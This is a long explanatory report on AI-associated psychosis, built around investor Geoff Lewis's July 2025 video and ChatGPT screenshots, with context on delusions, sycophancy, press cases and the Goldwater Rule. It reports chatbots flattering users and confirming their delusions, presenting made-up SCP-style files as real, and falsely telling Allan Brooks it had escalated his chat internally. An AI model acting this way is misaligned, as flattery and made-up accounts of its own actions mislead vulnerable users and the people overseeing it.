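# An OpenAI investor's apparent ChatGPT-linked breakdown and the debate over chatbots and psychosis

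## Psychosis, chatbots and the first reports of a link

AI-associated psychosis is psychosis that appears together with heavy use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots can cause it or only worsen an illness that has other causes. In July 2025, Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested heavily in OpenAI, posted a video and ChatGPT screenshots that many in the technology industry read as signs of a mental health crisis. By then, a Danish psychiatrist had been warning about AI-associated psychosis for almost two years, and American reporters had been collecting cases since May.

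### Psychosis, delusion and mania

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. The word covers a set of symptoms, not one disease. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, lists four kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations (seeing, hearing or feeling what is not there), disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. Any one of them is enough to count as psychosis. They occur in schizophrenia, in bipolar disorder and in delusional disorder, where a false belief may be almost the only symptom.

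A delusion is a fixed false belief that the person's culture does not share. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The word "fixed" is important because many healthy people half believe in a conspiracy or in a hidden order behind events. Girgis describes a rating scale from 0 to 6 on which a 1 or 2 is typical, 3 to 5 is a problem but not yet a delusion, and 6 means complete conviction. Someone who is 99 per cent sure still has a little doubt, which another person can work on. An odd idea therefore differs from a delusion partly in how the person holds it, and a stranger can't reliably judge that from a few posts online.

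Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, little sleep and poor judgement. It is the defining feature of bipolar disorder. Severe mania can include psychosis, often as delusions about one's own importance or mission.

Heredity is the best-known risk factor. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia at about 1 per cent in the general population, 5 per cent for someone with an affected sibling, 9 per cent with an affected parent and around 45 per cent with an affected twin. People with no family history can also develop it, because some of the genetic changes involved are new in the person who has them. Girgis gives 15 to 21 as the main years of onset, though psychosis can begin earlier or later. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lists more immediate risk factors: lost sleep,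 recent stress or trauma, and drugs, including cannabis, prescription stimulants and even caffeine.

Psychiatrists usually think these factors add up. A person has some vulnerability, often without knowing it, and an event pushes them over a threshold. For *AI and psychosis*, Gavin interviewed the University of Michigan psychiatrist Stephan Taylor, who listed a breakup, a sudden bereavement and trying a strong drug for the first time as typical triggers. Taylor suspected that a chatbot could be another, though he had not yet treated a patient whose psychosis was triggered by one.

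First-episode psychosis is the first time a person becomes psychotic, before any established diagnosis. Families and doctors often recognise it late, which does harm because people who get specialised care sooner tend to do better. One reason for the delay is that the person cannot recognise the main symptom as a symptom. "They think it's reality," James MacCabe, a psychiatrist at King's College London, said of people with delusions in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025). The visible signs, such as withdrawing from friends or falling behind at work, have many ordinary explanations, and no earlier episode has given anyone cause for suspicion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people early in a first episode often use a search engine to look into their strange perceptions, and they can now use a chatbot instead.

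The press reports below repeatedly describe people as having "no history of mental illness". If accurate, this rules out a relapse but not an illness that was already developing, because nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. The developer trains the model on an enormous collection of writing until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word follows a given stretch of text. When a user sends a message, the model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, and gives each possible next fragment a probability. The software adds one of the likelier fragments to the end, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

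Nothing in this basic loop checks the text against the world. The model produces true sentences when they are the likely continuation, as they nearly always are for a question about boiling an egg. For a question about whether the universe is sending someone messages, the likely continuation depends heavily on how the person asked and what the conversation already contains. If it contains forty messages about a secret pattern, the model continues from all of them. Pierre and colleagues similarly write that the output mirrors the user's content and style, and that the design does not aim for accuracy.

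A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human approval. People rate answers or choose between them, and the training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they preferred. Models "get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like", as the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor put it in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Much of a chatbot's patient and encouraging tone comes from this training. Because people tend to like hearing that they are right, it can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

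Sycophancy varies between models, and researchers have since measured it. In the spring of 2025 it was obvious enough that people joked about it. Most ChatGPT users then had GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The company withdrew one update to the model after finding the result "overly flattering or agreeable". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "it glazes too much", using slang for heavy flattery.

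Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues point out that ChatGPT displays the user's prompt and the model's output as messages and replies, like a phone chat between two people. This layout may add to a user's feeling that somebody is there, even if the user knows that a program is calculating likely words.

### Østergaard's warning in 2023

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, started from that gap between knowing and feeling. In August 2023 he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to describe, but trying ChatGPT himself had given him a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for such people, as he says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

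Østergaard wrote in the editorial that the exchange is so lifelike that users easily get the impression of a real person, while knowing there is none. He thought it likely that this "cognitive dissonance", the strain of holding two incompatible impressions at once, could fuel delusions in people already inclined to them. He also worried about chatbots that obligingly confirm far-fetched ideas. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) retells some of the scenarios Østergaard invented as illustrations. In one, a user believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a user believes he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet. Østergaard asked clinicians to get to know the technology so they would recognise such cases if they came.

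Østergaard's hypothesis concerned only people prone to psychosis. The idea had precedents. Patients have long believed that radios were listening to them or that satellites were tracking them, and new technologies regularly appear in delusions soon after they enter people's homes. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can address users by name and agree with them. In later statements, Østergaard emphasizes this habit of confirmation, which he attributes to training on user feedback, more than dissonance.

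Dolan reports that the editorial drew roughly 100 views a month until May 2025 and more than 1,300 in June. Meanwhile, users, relatives and journalists had begun writing to Østergaard with accounts of very long chats that turned odd ideas into convictions. He says he is now "quite certain" that chatbots play a causal part, but adds that his opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. In Aarhus University's *New research*, his group has since looked for harm in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients.

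### The press reports of spring and early summer 2025

The jump in readers followed news coverage. In early May 2025, *Rolling Stone* described people whose partners had come to treat ChatGPT as holy. One man, a teacher's partner, believed ChatGPT was a divine mentor. It gave him titles such as "river walker" and urged him to outgrow his human relationships.

On 10 June, Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) reported more cases of this kind, most of them from worried families. One woman's former husband called the chatbot "Mama" and announced that he was a messiah in a new AI religion. Another man had wanted help with a screenplay, but within weeks he believed that he and ChatGPT had the task of rescuing the planet from climate disaster. His story is nearly the same as the case Østergaard had made up two years before. Because people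 with grandiose delusions were trying to save the world long before chatbots existed, this eerie resemblance is weaker evidence of a link than it may seem.

Other users came to believe in conspiracies. ChatGPT told one man that it had found evidence that the FBI was targeting him, and that he could read secret CIA files with his mind. The best-known case of the period is that of Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of Kashmir Hill's report in *The New York Times* of 13 June, begins with his story. Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that people live in a digital copy of the world controlled by a powerful computer. The answers became personal. "This world wasn't built for you," ChatGPT told him in a passage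 that Longreads (2025) quotes. "It was built to contain you." At the worst point he spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT. Hill found no history of mental illness that might have explained a break with reality.

Hill also wrote about a woman named Allyson, who felt that ChatGPT put her in touch with nonphysical beings and came to regard one of them, rather than her husband, as her true partner. She had degrees in psychology and social work and told Hill that she knew what mental illness looks like, according to an excerpt in Information for Practice's *They asked an A.I. chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling*.

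Some people believed that they had made a scientific discovery. On 28 June Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) described a man who began with questions about a permaculture and construction project, moved on to philosophy, and became convinced that he had created a sentient AI and "broken" mathematics and physics with it. He stopped sleeping, lost weight and lost his job, and doctors eventually committed him to a psychiatric hospital. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had a similar experience that became public only later. He asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025, and it was soon telling him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world, according to Michigan Public (2026). In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed hidden truths in physics, math and philosophy among the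 typical revelations in such cases.

The reports are uneven as evidence. Many of the accounts came from relatives or friends, often anonymously, and from people who already blamed ChatGPT, and Futurism asked readers for more in both articles. Accounts gathered this way cannot show how common the problem is, or whether the same person would have fallen ill that summer without a chatbot. The chat logs are better evidence. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, read some of them and said the chatbot was making delusions worse. Joseph Pierre, the lead author of the UCSF case report, reviewed others and agreed that the users appeared to have a form of delusional psychosis. But neither had examined the users. The logs show ChatGPT agreeing with people who seem to have been seriously unwell, but they are much weaker evidence of how those people became ill.

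The people's backgrounds also varied. In the second Futurism article, one woman had bipolar disorder and one man had schizophrenia. Both had controlled their conditions with medication for years but stopped taking it while involved with a chatbot, ChatGPT in her case and Microsoft's Copilot in his. Stopping medication can bring on a relapse by itself. Torres, who was 42, and another man in his early forties reportedly had no psychiatric history. They were about twice the usual age at which schizophrenia appears, which could point to a different condition. In several of the accounts, the person hardly slept and was full of grand plans, which would fit mania. The families may also not have known of earlier trouble, and Pierre and colleagues warn that a careful clinical history might have turned up risk factors that reporters missed.

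### A name for it

Social media users were writing about "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" by May, Futurism used "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline in June, and "AI psychosis" was in general use by August. None of these terms is a diagnosis. A doctor who admits such a patient will record something like a brief psychotic disorder or a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Psychiatrists who use the popular term tend to add a disclaimer. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses it strictly as a descriptive label. MacCabe doubts that even the word "psychosis" is accurate, because the reported cases consist mostly of delusions without the other symptoms. Pierre's view is similar, though he thinks the word is accurate as long as the emphasis is on delusions.

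The "AI" in "AI psychosis" is the bigger problem, because the term sounds like "AI-caused psychosis". The UCSF group, which includes the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma, writes "AI-associated psychosis", and this report uses that term from here on, except when quoting others. It means only that psychosis and heavy chatbot use appeared together. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes several roles the chatbot might have played in such cases: a catalyst that brings on new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, or merely the object of the delusion.

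## What Geoff Lewis posted in July 2025 and what can be known from it

Geoff Lewis was already a public figure and published the material himself, whereas most of the people in the spring reports were private individuals whose stories became public through relatives. His material consists only of a video, a set of screenshots and a few follow-up posts. No doctor who treated him has spoken publicly, and nobody has published the full conversations behind the screenshots.

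### Lewis, Bedrock and OpenAI

Lewis grew up in Calgary, earned a commerce degree at Queen's University in Ontario and became a technology entrepreneur in 2009, according to *Geoff Lewis*, his biography on the website of his investment firm, Bedrock. He spent several years as a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and has sat on the boards of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, and Nu Holdings, a digital bank. In 2018 he founded Bedrock, which makes large early investments in a small number of technology companies. The firm says the money it manages grew from $127 million at the start to more than $2 billion in 2025. That figure doesn't measure Lewis's own wealth, though some commentary in July 2025 called him a billionaire.

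Bedrock looks for what it calls "narrative violations", companies that fit poorly with the story most investors currently believe. In its March 2025 anniversary letter, *"In Search of Narrative Violations," seven years on*, the firm credits its success to betting against prevailing narratives and lists OpenAI as its first example.

The exact size of Bedrock's stake in OpenAI is not public. Lewis had written that Bedrock took part in every financing round from the spring of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In November 2024 he announced that he was "delighted to quadruple down this week", which made OpenAI the largest holding in Bedrock's third and fourth main funds. Joe Wilkins, a correspondent for Futurism, collected these statements in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* and estimated that the two funds together probably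 hold hundreds of millions of dollars. The OpenAI share of that total could be much smaller.

Lewis also talked about the company on television. In February 2025 he appeared on a CNBC podcast episode, *OpenAI’s Future & the Price of Tariffs 2/13/25*, to discuss competition in AI and Elon Musk, who was then bidding for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Bedrock's website lists appearances on Yahoo Finance in late April and on CNBC again on 1 May, less than eleven weeks before the video.

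### The video

Lewis posted the video on X on 15 July with the caption "It's time." He calls it "a transmission, for the record" and says that for eight years he has been the main target of a "non-governmental system" that is "not visible, but operational". He says the system "inverts signal until the person carrying it looks unstable", without attacking or banning anybody, so that other people start to wonder whether the target is the problem. He also says it suppresses "recursion" and goes after people who are "recursive". In mathematics and programming, recursion means a procedure calling itself, but Lewis uses the word differently and tells viewers that most of them won't know what it means.

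Much of Lewis's evidence consists of ordinary frustrations in an investor's work: unanswered emails, a partner who says "we're pausing diligence" (the checks before a deal) and never comes back to it, veiled questions, and remarks such as "he's brilliant, but something just feels off". Some of this may well have happened. If colleagues were saying such things, people around Lewis had noticed a change before the video appeared. But Lewis is the only source for these remarks. He gave no dates for them, and he reported them while describing a system that he said worked through whispers.

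The later part of the video alarmed people. Lewis says a single individual created the system with him as its first target, and that it has since harmed more than 7,000 people by disrupting funds, relationships and careers. He says it has also "extinguished 12 lives", and he says of the dead, "They weren't unstable. They were erased." Lewis doesn't name the individual or any of the twelve in the passages that Wilkins quotes, so a reporter would have had nothing to check.

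None of these passages mentions ChatGPT. Wilkins connected them to it partly because talk of recursion, mirrors and signals had come up repeatedly in his outlet's earlier cases. Shared vocabulary is suggestive, but it can spread through social media as easily as from a chatbot. Lewis supplied a more direct connection to ChatGPT two days later.

### The screenshots

On 17 July Lewis posted screenshots of ChatGPT's answers to him. *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, preserves the full caption. Lewis introduces himself as one of OpenAI's earliest backers and says he has long used GPT to pursue his core value, truth. "Over years, I mapped the Non-Governmental System," he writes, and then, "Over months, GPT independently recognized and sealed the pattern." He adds that the pattern now lives "at the root of the model". He seems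 to have meant that the language model itself had absorbed his discovery, but chatting with ChatGPT doesn't change the underlying model.

Lewis's prompts in the screenshots specify the kind of answer he wants. One starts "Return the logged containment entry" and describes an entry about an actor whose "recursive outputs" had set off some protocol in the model. It ends with "Confirm sealed classification and exclude interpretive pathology." Lewis assumes in the prompt that a secret file exists and asks ChatGPT to confirm that it is secret. The prompt's last three words look like an instruction not to treat the matter as illness, though Lewis never explained them.

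In response, ChatGPT produced an entry with a serial number, a blacked-out access level and an actor codenamed "Mirrorthread", classed as a "non-physical entity". Another screenshot lists containment measures. Readers soon noticed that the screenshots closely resembled the horror stories on the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction website, which are written as secret files on paranormal objects.

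The word "independently" in the caption is hard to reconcile with that prompt, since Lewis had supplied most of the story before ChatGPT added anything. The screenshots may also come from late in a long exchange, when he and ChatGPT could have been repeating each other's words for weeks. Readers can't tell which of them first mentioned containment or sealed patterns because Lewis did not post the beginning of the conversation.

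Know Your Meme counted more than 3 million views for the video in a week and more than 4 million for the screenshots in five days, but only about 1,000 likes for each.

Lewis saw that people thought he was unwell, and he rejected the idea. "The video wasn't a collapse," he wrote in a follow-up quoted in The Daily Dot's *I’ve never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly*. "It was clarity." He wrote that people who could not control it had called it "insanity, drugs, or delusion". He insisted that the system was real and that he had "receipts", or proof. In another post he said that he had stored them in several places and had no current plans to release them, and there is no public record of him releasing them since.

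### The first reactions

Wilkins's article appeared on 18 July. Its hedged headline attributes the judgement to Lewis's peers, and Wilkins writes that Lewis "may be suffering some type of crisis", unless it was all experimental performance art. Lewis did not answer Wilkins's request for comment. When Wilkins asked OpenAI about Lewis, the company sent a general statement from an earlier story.

Jason Calacanis and Alex Wilhelm, the hosts of the technology podcast *This Week in Startups*, reacted more carefully than most early commentators. Calacanis said that people were trying to work out whether Lewis was doing performance art or "going through an episode", and that he couldn't tell. He found the video disturbing and wanted somebody to get Lewis help. Wilhelm said there was "zero shame in getting help" and hoped that, if this was not a performance, the people close to Lewis would take him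 somewhere he could get it.

Doubt of this kind made sense in the first week, because strange videos are a known way to get attention on X and Lewis made his living by backing stories that other people dismissed. The performance theory has since become less likely. Lewis defended the video's claims in later posts, and more than a year has gone by without anyone revealing a joke, a film or an art project. Staging the video would also have been risky for a fund manager, because his own investors would learn from it that other people were backing away from him. None of this proves that he was ill, but the hosts' advice did not depend on knowing whether he was, because a worried phone call from a friend would have done him little harm if he was performing.

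On 23 July Wilkins followed up with *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*, which gathered posts by engineers, founders and researchers. Lewis again did not respond. Hish Bouabdallah, a software engineer who had worked at Apple and Twitter, asked Lewis's friends and family to check on him because he "doesn't seem alright". Others made jokes. Nobody Wilkins quotes in either article reports having talked to Lewis about the posts. The "peers" in the first headline were people in the same industry, whose knowledge of his state of mind came from the video and screenshots everyone else had seen.

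### What came first

Outsiders have inferred both that Lewis was psychotic and that he used the chatbot heavily. His posts contain beliefs that nearly everyone who commented found false, and he expressed them with complete confidence. A psychiatrist would want to know whether he could doubt those beliefs, how he was sleeping, and whether he or anyone in his family had had earlier episodes, but none of this is publicly known. Lewis says he used the chatbot over months, but no figure for his daily use is public.

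The order of events matters most in judging whether ChatGPT caused Lewis's belief. In the video, he dates the start of his experience to eight years earlier, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. His caption likewise says that the mapping took years and that GPT confirmed what he already had over the last few months. Taken literally, his account would mean that the chatbot did not originate the belief and at most strengthened it.

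Taking Lewis's claim literally is risky. Someone who becomes convinced in May that a hidden enemy is working against them can reread old emails, find the enemy there too, and sincerely say that it has been going on for years. "Mapped" is also vague. It could refer to a settled belief that Lewis had held since 2017 or to a run of business disappointments that only became a "system" once he started discussing them with ChatGPT. The dated chat logs and the memories of people who worked with him before 2025 would help a great deal here, but neither is public.

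Some of the coverage lost the order of events in Lewis's account. In his second article, Wilkins wrote that Lewis claimed to have used ChatGPT to uncover a shadowy "non-government agency". Lewis had written "system", and he had said that he uncovered it himself and that GPT then recognised it. He doesn't blame ChatGPT for anything in the posts, and it was other people who suggested that it had harmed him.

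### The Goldwater Rule

Psychiatrists were mostly absent from the public discussion of Lewis himself, which is partly explained by a professional rule against giving opinions on public figures they have not examined. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who answered, 1,189 said that he was unfit, though they had not examined him. They made up about half of those who replied but less than a tenth of those asked. Goldwater sued for defamation and won. The American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule in 1973, according to *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017) by Maria Oquendo, who was the association's president when she wrote it.

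The rule is Section 7.3 of the association's ethical principles, and *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* quotes its wording. A psychiatrist may share general expertise with the public, but it is unethical to offer a professional opinion on a particular person without having examined that person and obtained proper authorization. The rule covers people who are in the public eye and people who have made personal information public through the media. Lewis clearly belongs to the second group, since he made his thoughts public by posting the video. Posting it did not mean he agreed to be diagnosed in public.

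The American Psychiatric Association gives three reasons for its rule against offering a professional opinion about someone without consent and an examination. Psychiatric evaluations require consent. An opinion without an examination lacks the methods that make it worth having, chiefly taking a medical history and meeting the person. Such opinions can also stigmatize people who have a mental illness. In 2017 the association's ethics committee added that the rule covers every professional opinion, including the opinion that someone does not have a disorder. The rule therefore barred members from reassuring the public about Lewis as well as from diagnosing him, so the lack of psychiatrists vouching for his health is not evidence about it either way.

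Only the association's members have to follow the rule, as Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* makes clear, so journalists, engineers and investors can write what they like. In July 2025, a little perversely, the people with the least training made the most definite statements. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur, gave both a diagnosis and a cause when he wrote on the day of the screenshots that "AI-induced psychosis" had for the first time affected "a well-respected and high achieving individual". Joseph Pierre, the UCSF psychiatrist whom Wilkins quotes in his first article, had made his remarks for an earlier story, and they concern people's trust in chatbots generally.

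Some clinicians reject the rule. MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (May 2026) reported on a group of physicians who had publicly declared the president unfit. People who break the rule in such cases usually cite a civic duty to warn the public about someone with great power. The association does not accept that argument even for politicians, and it would be much weaker for Lewis, who held no public office. He might have needed help from the people near him, who could have offered it without a stranger's diagnosis.

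### Since July 2025

Lewis has kept his position. On 18 September 2025, two months after the posts, Bedrock (2025) announced that it had appointed Michael Liftik, a former official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as its chief legal and governance officer. The announcement quotes Lewis as founder and managing partner. A January 2026 copy of his biography on the firm's website gives the same title and still lists OpenAI among the core investments. The latest profile to mention him, F4 Fund's *Bedrock*, last updated on 1 September 2026, does the same.

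Neither the September announcement nor *After Performance* (2025), an unsigned memo Bedrock published in October, mentions the video or the screenshots. Lewis's job title is not evidence about his health, since people run companies while ill and after recovering, and he may never have been ill. No later statement from him about the July posts has surfaced, and he has not withdrawn the claims or produced the proof he said he had.

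## The view that he took a machine's fiction for a discovery

Several of the engineers who replied to Lewis thought he had misunderstood the technology. In their view, ChatGPT had worked normally, continuing a text in the style of the prompt, and Lewis had treated the result as evidence even though there was no sealed file.

### What the engineers told Lewis

Austen Allred, an investor who founded the AI training program Gauntlet AI, replied to Lewis on 17 July, the day of the screenshots. He said that "this level of inference" was not a way to use ChatGPT, because such models readily make up connections to things that do not exist. Dolan quotes the end of the reply, where Allred wrote that ChatGPT "is still simply generating the next token" (a fragment of text). Jordan Burgess, a software engineer who had founded an AI startup, wrote, "This isn't as deep as you think it is," and added that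 ChatGPT will produce "semi-coherent gibberish if you ask it to".

Both replies would apply to almost any strange ChatGPT answer. In his second article, Wilkins quotes Jeremy Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford and former professor at the University of Queensland, who tried to explain why the gibberish looked like SCP Foundation stories in particular.

### Howard's feedback loop

Howard says the SCP wiki has more than 30 million words, about thirty times as many as the whole Harry Potter series. When a model's training data contains a lot of writing in one style, a prompt in a similar style will make the model answer in it. Howard thinks Lewis "happened across certain words and phrases" typical of the wiki, and that ChatGPT answered with more of them. The answers then "triggered Geoff in turn", so his next prompts contained still more of the wiki's vocabulary, in what Howard calls a "self-reinforcing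 feedback loop". He isn't surprised that the text gripped Lewis, since fans write these stories to be compelling.

The size of the wiki is weaker evidence than it seems, because modern training sets run to trillions of words and 30 million is at most a few thousandths of one per cent of that. The share of SCP fiction among texts containing *the words in the prompt* is more relevant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds of a random document being SCP fiction are 1 to 1,000, and that "containment", "logged", "sealed" and "protocols" are each ten times as common there as elsewhere. One of these words in a prompt raises the odds to 1 to 100. Two raise them to 1 to 10, three make them even, and four make SCP fiction ten times more likely than everything else combined. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, and real words are not independent clues, but its training has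 a broadly similar effect.

ChatGPT's answer then adds dozens more such words to the conversation, which makes a similar answer much more likely next time, even if the user adds little. If the user also borrows the new words, a plain answer about business or psychology becomes very unlikely until somebody changes the subject.

The claim about Lewis's side of the loop is harder to support. Howard had only the public posts as evidence, and they don't show Lewis picking up a word from ChatGPT and using it for the first time.

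### The screenshots beside a real entry

*How to Write an SCP*, the SCP Wiki's guide for new authors, gives a template with an item number, an object class (how hard the thing is to contain), special containment procedures, a description and optional addenda such as incident reports. Authors should use a "clinical tone", writing in the third person, avoiding opinions and preferring words like "subject" or "entity". They may also black out words.

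The table places ChatGPT's answers to Lewis next to SCP-079, an entry that Know Your Meme reproduces for comparison. In this story, a student's AI program becomes sentient on a home computer built in 1978.

| SCP-079 | ChatGPT's answers to Lewis |
| --- | --- |
| Item number: SCP-079 | Entry ID: #RZ-43.112-KAPPA |
| Clearance level: 2 | Access level: blacked out |
| Object class: Euclid | Type: non-institutional semantic actor |
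| Special containment procedures | Containment measures |
| Description of the object and its history | Incident summary |

The resemblance is strong but imperfect. Real entries have numbers beginning with "SCP", and the passages that Wilkins and Know Your Meme quote from the answers never mention the Foundation. Spy thrillers, video games and declassified files also have access levels and blacked-out words. The containment measures are the best evidence that the wiki was the source, but Lewis had put the word "containment" in his prompt.

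The answer also repeats much of the prompt. Lewis's "non-institutional semantic actor" reappears unchanged as the actor's type, and his request to "confirm sealed classification" becomes "Sealed Classification Confirmed". ChatGPT added a serial number, a codename and phrases such as "unbound linguistic process", none of which anyone could verify. In a screenshot transcribed by corbin, a user of the forum awful.systems, the file is about Lewis himself, described as having "initiated a recursion through GPT-4o". *The tech bros are making themselves sick*, published in the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day, concluded that Lewis had "accidentally triggered an SCP roleplay". That is a fair description of the text, though it doesn't establish what was happening to Lewis.

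### Why he would believe it

The loop explains the form of the answers, but the wiki's readers enjoy such files without believing them. Many people immediately recognized the style in the screenshots. One user joked on X that the SCP Foundation had accidentally created a "cognitohazard", the wiki's term for information that harms anyone who takes it in. The post got more than 29,000 likes in three days, far more than the screenshots did.

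The engineers' explanation for Lewis's belief is that he didn't understand the tool. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 July 2025, gives the most detailed version. Its writer thinks many users can't tell the functions OpenAI built into ChatGPT from the ones the model imitates. When asked to search, a chatbot with no web access may write that it is searching and then invent a link and a quotation. The writer also met a user who believed OpenAI had removed an official ChatGPT function for rating its own confidence, when the model had probably been making the numbers up. To someone who misunderstands the software in this way, a serial number and an access level look like the output of a real database, and the writer presumes that the elaborate formatting convinced Lewis for this reason.

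Max Spero suspected that Lewis had made a related mistake by not realizing that ChatGPT was drawing on what it had stored about him. Garbage Day quotes Spero as saying that Lewis "believes that anyone can reproduce his results".

An early backer of OpenAI could well have made both mistakes, because a venture capitalist can judge founders and markets without knowing how a model produces text. But those mistakes would explain only Lewis's claim that GPT had confirmed his discovery, not the belief itself, which by his own account was older. A mistaken idea of what ChatGPT can look up leaves most people with a wrong date or a dead link, and it doesn't lead anyone to believe in twelve murders.

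A mistake about software should also be easy to correct. Allred told Lewis about this one the same day, and Burgess and Howard did within the week, but Lewis has never publicly accepted the correction. That looks more like a fixed delusion than an ordinary error, although healthy people also refuse to back down in public, especially when their reputation is at stake.

The line between error and delusion is debatable. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questions the rule that a belief is not a delusion if the person's culture shares it. Under that rule, a thousand people whom social media persuades of the same strange thing are not psychotic, but a thousand people whom chatbots persuade of different strange things are. Alexander asks whether this is a real difference or "an accounting convention". If it is a convention, a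 person whom a chatbot has talked into a private fiction might be no more ill than a follower of an online conspiracy theory, and the engineers would be closer to the truth than the people who wrote about psychosis.

### Why nothing marked the text as fiction

ChatGPT never tells Lewis in the quoted screenshots that it is writing a story. Howard's account suggests a partial reason. The SCP website labels its entries as fiction, but the entries themselves are written as if they were factual, as the guide to clinical tone requires. A model that reproduces an entry without the surrounding website therefore reproduces the factual tone without the label.

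Something similar has happened without a user asking leading questions. AInauten's *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* summarizes a Futurism report on the AI answers above Google's search results. For several SCP entries, these answers described invented objects, containment procedures and victims as though they were real, sometimes without clearly saying that the material came from fan fiction.

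ChatGPT does sometimes label such text as fiction, though. When one forum user pasted in Lewis's prompt, ChatGPT refused at first. After a polite second request, it wrote a few paragraphs of similar jargon, which it introduced as a response for a fictional or science fiction setting. This was a single informal test on an unknown version of the model. It supports Howard's point about the style, since the prompt produced SCP-like text for someone else. It also suggests that something besides the prompt may have led ChatGPT to omit the label in Lewis's case, perhaps the preceding months of conversation or what it had stored about him.

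### Cases with no SCP content

Most of the known cases don't involve containment files. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) is about ChatGPT users' delusions, including a woman's belief in a promised soulmate. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of delusional users' conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs.

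The fullest comparison is with Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose question about pi grew into a supposed discovery. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyzed more than a million words of his conversations in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Adler found that ChatGPT told Brooks he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self showed he could not die.

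When Brooks realized that none of it was true, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks doubted this and pressed it, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had automatically triggered an internal moderation flag. Adler calls these false promises. They closely resemble the "sealed internal containment event" in Lewis's screenshots, because in both cases ChatGPT made up a process inside OpenAI's systems. Because Brooks's version was in the language of customer service, the resemblance favors the LessWrong essay's point about imitated functions over Howard's point about the wiki.

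Howard's argument can also cover these cases if each user triggers a different genre, such as a romance, a sermon or a physics lecture. This is probably right as a description, but the size of the SCP wiki then explains only Lewis's vocabulary.

A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* had noticed that GPT-4o drifts toward certain themes, including recursion, with many different users. The commenter wrote that whole sections of Reddit were full of writing like Lewis's, only "less SCP coded". Lewis had talked about recursion in his video, and he may have picked the word up from GPT-4o rather than happened on a phrase that set the model off.

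### What remains conjecture

Lewis's full logs remain private. corbin counted eight screenshots in the post. One shows the warning "saved memory full", so ChatGPT had stored a good deal about Lewis. That information could have shaped its answers, and nobody else has seen it.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data either, so one can only infer that it includes the SCP wiki. That inference is safe because the wiki is public and fans copy its entries to other sites, as Nambaseking01 did in *The SCP Foundation (Special Containment Procedures!)* on a forum for young programmers. ConFic Magazine, which covers this kind of fiction, had also found that ChatGPT could write in the format, though the magazine compared the likely quality to a reheated microwave meal. Howard's explanation depends on how strongly the wiki's text influences the model, which nobody outside OpenAI can say.

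### The advice to step away

Burgess told Lewis not to worry and that he could "come out of it". He wrote that the healthy thing would be to step away from ChatGPT and get more human connection. Allred's reply implies that it would also help to learn what the program can and can't do.

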